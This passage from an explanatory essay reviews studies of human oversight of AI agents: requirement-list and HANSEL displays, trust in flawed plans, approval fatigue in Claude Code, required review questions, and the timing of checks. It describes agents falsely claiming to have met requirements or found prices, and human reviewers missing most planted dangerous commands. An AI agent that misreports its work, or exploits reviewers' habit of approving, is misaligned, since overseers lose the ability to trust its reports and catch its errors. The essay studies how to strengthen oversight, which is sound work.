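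The study was too small to rule out that requirement lists help. With 24 wrong answers per display, the data are compatible with a true difference in detection of almost 30 percentage points in either direction. A study in which 12 people use both displays has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, and few changes to a display have an effect that large.

The result for speed is uncertain too, because its interval also includes zero. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues write that people found errors faster, which is true of these participants but may not hold for others.

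The interval for confidence barely excludes zero, and it is the only one of the nine intervals in the paper's results that does. If the design had no real effects and the nine comparisons were independent, at least one interval would still exclude zero more than a third of the time. The finding is somewhat credible mainly because it fits other evidence, such as the result that financial graphs made people more confident without making them more accurate.

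Small studies are better at showing that a problem can occur than at comparing how often it occurs. A handful of aquarium runs is enough to show that experienced users can overlook a guessed price in a long record, but it takes many more people to show that one format makes this less common than another.

### Ticks copied from the agent's own account

The researchers wrote the requirement lists by hand and followed the action record even where it was inaccurate, so they gave a green tick to requirements that the agent wrongly claimed to have met. This is realistic because software that produced such lists automatically would probably work from the same record.

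If the agent in the lamp example had written "delivery costs $80" at step 4 without finding a price, the requirement list would have shown every requirement ticked and no assumptions. The owner would have seen the claim in the record, the summary and the final answer, and a tick confirming it in the list. These would have looked like four separate confirmations, but all four would have come from the same mistake. The person who ordered the pizza trusted the record in the same way.

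A wrong tick may be worse than no mark, because it gives a reviewer less reason to open the screenshot. The researchers suspect the ticks contributed to people's higher confidence, but they did not test a version without them. One participant complained that a tick made the system look completely certain. Another accepted an answer because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, so the list can give the same false reassurance as a flowchart.

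Software could avoid some of this by checking each requirement against the web page and ticking it only if the page contains the fact. That would catch an invented delivery charge. It would be less reliable at catching a real price that applies to a different kind of customer, because that price would be on the page.

### Evidence that people can use

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, tried to shorten the record without summarising it. They first went through 96 finished runs by hand and found that the average run had 12 steps, only 3 of which were needed to trace how the agent reached its answer. The rest were mostly page loading, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

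Their program, HANSEL, uses a language model to find the pages the answer relied on. It then opens those pages live, with the same search terms, filters and scroll position the agent had, and highlights the relevant parts in red. An ordinary link would usually open the site without the filters, so the reviewer would have to set them again.

In one run, a user asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. The agent applied the student filter and sorted by price, but it searched in Highland Park, a different city. The search would look sensible in a flowchart, but HANSEL shows the page with the wrong city highlighted, and the user can type "Detroit" and see the correct results.

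The researchers tested HANSEL with 14 people recruited through a university. Each did eight tasks, four with HANSEL and four with a standard display that gave the agent's answer and links to the pages it had visited. Both displays included the full action record. Half the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had to submit the correct answer, not just notice errors.

| | Standard display | HANSEL |
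|---|---|---|
| Correct submissions when the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Correct submissions when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Average time for correct submissions | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The time saving (p < 0.001) and the rise in confidence were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not (p = 0.29). The evidence on speed is stronger than in the study of the combined design. The accuracy results are similar, since this study found two more correct submissions on the wrong answers and the earlier one found no gain in detection.

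In screen recordings, people using the standard display often repeated the agent's search in a separate browser, which seems to have taken up much of their time. With HANSEL, they completed half of their correct submissions without leaving the program, compared with 2 of 42 with the standard display. Some used the highlighted pages as a starting point for their own checks. Others only confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions and accepted the answer without checking whether those actions were right.

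People using HANSEL were right slightly more often, so their higher confidence may be partly justified. But confidence rose by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, while accuracy rose by at most 7 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues see a risk of overreliance and suggest that the display could mark uncertain steps or require people to inspect certain parts before accepting an answer.

People may check less carefully in ordinary use than in either experiment. A researcher was present throughout each HANSEL session, and participants knew they had to submit correct answers. The recorded runs also came from models that completed only about 40% of the benchmark tasks. Newer agents probably make fewer mistakes, and reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

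HANSEL can reveal when an agent has gathered no evidence. In one run the agent answered from memory without opening any relevant page, so there was no evidence to display, and the empty screen would warn the user. But HANSEL cannot show a page that the agent should have opened and did not. If a third wholesaler sells the lamps for $600, the owner will see two correct prices, correctly highlighted, but not the better offer.

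## Why plausible plans are approved, and whether required questions help

In the experiments with agents, new displays made people more confident but did little to help them find errors. One likely reason is that reviewers mostly check whether each step sounds reasonable, and the steps of a wrong plan can sound as reasonable as those of a right one.

Suppose the shop owner wants to win back customers who have bought nothing this year, and a program proposes this plan:

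1. Export the customer list from the shop software.
2. Remove everyone who has ordered since 1 January.
3. Create a discount code for 10% off.
4. Email the code to everyone left on the list.

Each step makes sense and follows from the one before. But some people on the list have asked the shop not to email them, and no step removes them. To notice this, the owner has to ask who will get the email instead of whether the steps make sense.

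Now suppose the program adds a heading to each step, an estimate of how long it will take, and a sentence explaining why it matters. The plan is as wrong as before, but it looks more careful. If this polish lowers the owner's suspicion of flawed and sound plans equally, her d′ stays the same and she approves more of both. For example, an owner who used to reject 40% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones might now reject 23% and 4%. She would probably also feel surer of her approvals, because less in the plans bothered her.

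### Trust in flawed plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge such plans. The study recruited 347 people online to work with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model now several years old. The analysis covers 248 of them, leaving out people who failed an attention check and four who produced mostly low-quality plans. The agent wrote a numbered plan for an everyday task and then carried it out in a simulation, turning each main step into one action, such as a payment. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action during the run, some could do both, and some could do neither.

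The agent's plans for the three riskier of the six tasks had flaws, and its plans for the other three were sound. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The table shows the results for the 63 participants who could not change anything.

| Task | Researchers' verdict on the plan | Participants who trusted it | Runs that ended correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
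| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, these people trusted 86% of the plans the researchers judged flawed and 87% of those judged sound, so their d′ was close to zero.

The flaw in the currency plan was easy to overlook. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars in two separate transactions, but the plan put both in one step. The agent performs only one action per step, so it left one transaction out. The tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan looks correct to anyone who isn't applying it.

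Some of the researchers' verdicts are open to question. They classed the credit card plan as flawed, but it led to the right outcome 78% of the time, so trusting it was not unreasonable. They classed the Japan plan as sound, but the agent usually went on to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Even if we ignore the verdicts, trust was a poor guide to outcomes. It stayed between 79% and 94% while the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%.

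The experiment cannot show whether risk makes people more careful, because every risky task had a flawed plan and every low-risk task had a sound one. Participants also had no real money at stake apart from a bonus of 5p for each good plan or correct result. People might read a plan more closely if it involved their own bank account.

### What editing did

Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits raised the average rating of the currency plan from 2.0 to about 2.3 on the researchers' five-point scale, and 10% to 13% of runs of the currency task then succeeded. But editing made the television repair plan and all three sound plans slightly worse. The alarm task succeeded in about 92% of runs when people could not edit the plan and 78% when they could.

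Participants deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. Correcting the currency plan required splitting a step. Many of the deletions may have been attempts to shorten a plan rather than correct it, because some participants complained that the plans were too detailed.

Editing also did not align trust with quality. In all four groups, people's trust matched the researchers' verdict about half the time. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

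People who edited plans were less confident in them, and people who supervised the run were less confident in the run. Those who could do neither were the most confident overall. Doubt is useful when a plan is flawed, but these averages include sound plans too, and the extra doubt did not help people tell sound plans from flawed ones.

### Choosing between two plans

A reviewer might do better with two plans to compare, because differences between them could prompt questions that a single plan would not. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell which of two plans will help them more.

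The study used 300 mathematics and trivia questions, each with two plans written by a language model. The 126 participants chose the plan they thought would help them more, but the software then gave them one of the two at random. They followed it one step at a time, using a calculator or a web search, and had three minutes to answer. The researchers combined accuracy and speed into one measure of how much each plan helped, adjusted for the skill of the people who used it.

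The plan most people preferred was the more helpful one in 52% of the mathematics pairs and 56% of the trivia pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and with 150 pairs of each type, chance could explain both results. For 129 of the 300 questions, most people preferred the plan that helped less. Individuals did about as well with the plan they turned down as with the one they chose, so differences in personal taste do not explain the mismatch between preference and helpfulness.

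One question concerned a basketball player who scored 345 points in 15 games. In each game she made 4 free throws, worth one point each, and 5 two-point shots. How many three-point shots did she average? The two plans went roughly like this:

- Plan A works with the season's totals. It subtracts 60 points for free throws and 150 for two-point shots, which leaves 135 points, or 45 three-point shots. Dividing by 15 games gives 3.
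- Plan B works with one game. It divides 345 by 15 to get 23 points, subtracts 4 and 10, and divides the remaining 9 points by 3, which also gives 3.

Most people preferred plan A, but only 30% of those who used it got the right answer, while everyone who used plan B did. Balepur and colleagues suggest that plan A felt more familiar. Plan B keeps the numbers small, which is easy to miss until you do the sums.

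Both of those plans were correct. In another pair, one plan was neatly laid out but led to a wrong answer, while the other was correct but ended with a needless instruction to round the result. Everyone preferred the wrong plan. The needless instruction apparently put people off more than the error, which they had not noticed. Similarly, the people with the alarm plan may have cut necessary steps to make it tidier.

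Simple features of the text partly predicted which plan people preferred. People liked plans with fewer steps and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. Shorter plans helped a little with trivia, but none of these features predicted which plan was more helpful in mathematics.

This experiment probably understates how well people can judge plans. Only about seven people followed each plan, so the measure of helpfulness is noisy, and noise pushes its agreement with people's judgments towards 50% even if they have some insight. The experiment also measured something slightly different from error detection. In 100 failed attempts examined from the least helpful plans, most failures came from carrying out a correct step badly. Such failures matter if the owner will follow the plan herself, but less if an agent will.

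### Approval rates in coding tools

Programmers who use AI agents make approval decisions all day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to an Anthropic figure reported in the newsletter Resilient Cyber. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97% and said that manual review can become a habit.

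A high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless. Anthropic notes that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 990 of them, or 99%. A reviewer who rejects 30 at random without reading any would approve 97%, and would most likely stop none of the harmful ones.

Tests with deliberately planted errors are much more informative. According to a blog post by Hyrax about Anthropic's announcement, testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands they saw (13.6%), while Anthropic's automatic classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

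Those detection rates are alarming, but they don't show why people did worse as the session went on. Hyrax attributes the decline to fatigue. The cause could also be a shift in criterion, since people who have approved dozens of harmless requests reasonably expect another, like the radiologists who missed more cancers when cancers were rare. Telling the two apart would require the false-alarm rate at each stage. A fair comparison with the classifier would also require the number of harmless commands that the people and the classifier each blocked. Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval as the default, so an independent test would be valuable.

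Approval rates for whole plans seem to be much lower. Hyrax says that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through requests for single commands. That may be right, since plans appear less often and give readers more to disagree with. But developers can also reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't show whether they catch every flawed plan or miss many of them.

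### Questions that people must answer first

Designers can try to break the habit of approving with a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", pauses in which doctors reconsider a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to decisions made with AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). According to Ghosh and colleagues, that study found that forcing people to think reduced overreliance compared with simply explaining the AI's advice, but people often found the most effective designs frustrating.

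Ghosh and colleagues tried the approach on plans, with two kinds of required question:

- The assumptions question asks what the AI must have assumed when it chose a particular step. People pick from a few suggested answers or write their own.
- The what-if question asks which step is the most critical, and then what would happen if that step failed or changed.

For the owner's email plan, the assumptions question about step 4 could be "What does the program assume about the people on this list?" One possible answer, that they are all willing to receive email, would expose the error. With the what-if question, she might choose step 3 and consider what would happen if the discount code didn't work, which is a sensible concern but unrelated to the error.

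The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Each draft followed its plan, including any errors.

| Task | Seeded error in the plan |
|---|---|
| Write a short library notice (a warm-up) | None |
| Analyse reviews of an app | A wrong step |
| Write a persuasive essay | None |
| Reorganise the minutes of a council meeting | A missing step |
| Summarise a news article | Irrelevant steps |

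Participants read the plan and draft, rated how ready both were to use, answered any required questions, rated both again and wrote comments. One group answered the assumptions question, another the what-if question and a third both. The fourth group had no question and clicked a button to proceed. The researchers counted a verdict as accurate if the comments identified the seeded error, or correctly found none.

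### Two analyses that contradict each other

In the raw results, overreliance was lowest among people who answered the assumptions question and highest among those who answered the what-if question. These two groups differed significantly (p = 0.008), but neither differed significantly from the people who answered no question. The abstract's claim that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" matches the ranking, but the raw results do not establish that it was better than a plain button with no question.

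The paper's appendix then reports a mixed-effects model, which accounts for differences between people and between tasks. Its estimates are in the opposite order:

| Required question | People | Rank by raw accuracy | Accuracy estimated by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | 1 (best) | 33% |
| Both | 59 | 2 | 42% |
| None | 60 | 3 | 52% |
| What-if | 50 | 4 (worst) | 58% |

In the model, the odds of an accurate verdict were less than half as high with the assumptions question as with no question (odds ratio 0.45, 95% interval 0.27 to 0.75, p = 0.002). Taken literally, this result means that the question the paper recommends made people worse at judging plans.

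The most likely explanation is that the model predicted wrong verdicts instead of accurate ones. That would reverse the order of all four groups, as in the table. It would also explain why the model shows higher accuracy on the three tasks with seeded errors, when raw accuracy was lower on them. The paper describes the model's results as consistent with the raw ones, which they would be if the labels were reversed.

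If that is what happened, the true estimates would be 67% accuracy with the assumptions question and 48% with no question, which would be a large benefit. But reversing the labels does not resolve every inconsistency. The model's estimates for the assumptions and what-if groups differ by 25 points, while the effect size in the raw data implies a gap of about 12. The appendix also gives a second p-value, 0.33, for the comparison between the assumptions question and no question, adjusted for multiple comparisons. Adjusting a p-value of 0.002 for the six possible comparisons among four groups should raise it to only about 0.01.

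The paper therefore supports only the conclusion that the assumptions question worked better than the what-if question on these tasks. Someone would have to reanalyse the data to find out whether either question is better than none.

Uneven dropout weakens even the narrow conclusion. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in rotation, so the groups should have started at almost the same size. The group with no question ended with 60 people and the assumptions group with 45, so about 15 more people must have dropped out of the assumptions group. If the least patient people left, those who stayed would have been more careful reviewers whatever the question. The what-if group also lost people, though, so dropout may not account for the whole gap between it and the assumptions group.

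### What the questions made people look at

Interviews with 12 other people suggest how a required question could help. These participants saw both the plan and the finished draft. Only four read the plan first, while five concentrated on the draft and three went back to the plan only when they needed it. Both kinds of question sent people back to steps they had skipped, and often to the source material. One participant had skimmed the draft about the app reviews and didn't know how to start checking it. When the assumptions question made them choose a step, they noticed that the AI seemed to have assumed access to information that was not in the source.

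This resembles the route experiment, in which pilots who had to sketch their own route looked more closely at the storms. But the assumptions question is asked only about steps already in the plan, so no question is asked about a missing step. The owner might still notice the missing step while thinking about step 4, as in the example above, but only if she chooses step 4. Each type of error appeared in only one task, so the experiment cannot show whether the questions helped less with missing steps.

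The suggested answers may also have given people new information. A language model wrote them for each step, and an answer that spells out a bad assumption is close to a comment that points out the error. The experimenters could have separated the effect of thinking from the effect of reading by showing one group the same answers without requiring a choice.

People's opinions of the questions were again a poor guide to whether the questions reduced overreliance. Those who answered both questions rated them more helpful than those who answered only one, but their overreliance was not significantly lower. The paper reports that participants found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question, but the difference in ratings was not significant. In the interviews, six of the 12 participants preferred the assumptions question and four preferred the what-if question.

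Answering required questions could also become a habit. Each participant answered them for only five tasks, whereas a programmer might see 50 requests in a session. If the suggested answers are always on the screen and none of them counts as wrong, picking the first one is nearly as easy as clicking "approve". Asking for something the software can check, such as the name of the step that removes unsubscribed people, would make it harder to answer out of habit.

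### When to check a long task

A required question can only help with errors that are visible when the question appears. An agent may take dozens of steps after someone approves its plan, and most commercial agents rarely ask for confirmation during those steps.

Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to update the shop's website, and one mistake at a random point spoils everything after it. If the owner checks only at the end, the agent will have to redo about 20 steps on average. If she checks every ten steps and always notices the mistake, it will have to redo about five, but she will be interrupted three more times. Checking after every step would waste almost none of the agent's work but take a great deal of her time.

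In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) modelled this trade-off. They first watched eight people supervise agents. The participants commonly confirmed whether the result was right, diagnosed where it had gone wrong, corrected the error and had the agent redo the work from there. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. The model estimates how long these steps take and places checks to minimize the expected total time.

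In a test with 48 people, the model's schedule reduced the average time to complete a task by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 people preferred it. These results do not show that people caught a larger share of errors. The time saved also depends on people noticing an error at the check. If the owner misses a mistake at the check after step 10, the agent builds another ten steps on it. If the testers' decline from 17% to 5% is typical, each extra check could make the later ones less reliable.

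The best moment to intervene also depends on where the error arises, as two tasks in He and colleagues' experiment illustrate. The currency plan was wrong from the start, and participants could not add a step once the run had begun. None of those who could intervene only during the run got a correct result. The Japan plan was sound, and the error came when the agent chose an itinerary. The success rate on that task was 23% for people who could intervene only during the run and 6% for those who could not intervene at all.

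With the win-back email, the owner would catch the missing step in a check before the run only if she thought of people who had unsubscribed. In a check just before step 4, she could look at the actual list of recipients and might recognise someone who had asked the shop to stop writing, before any email went out.
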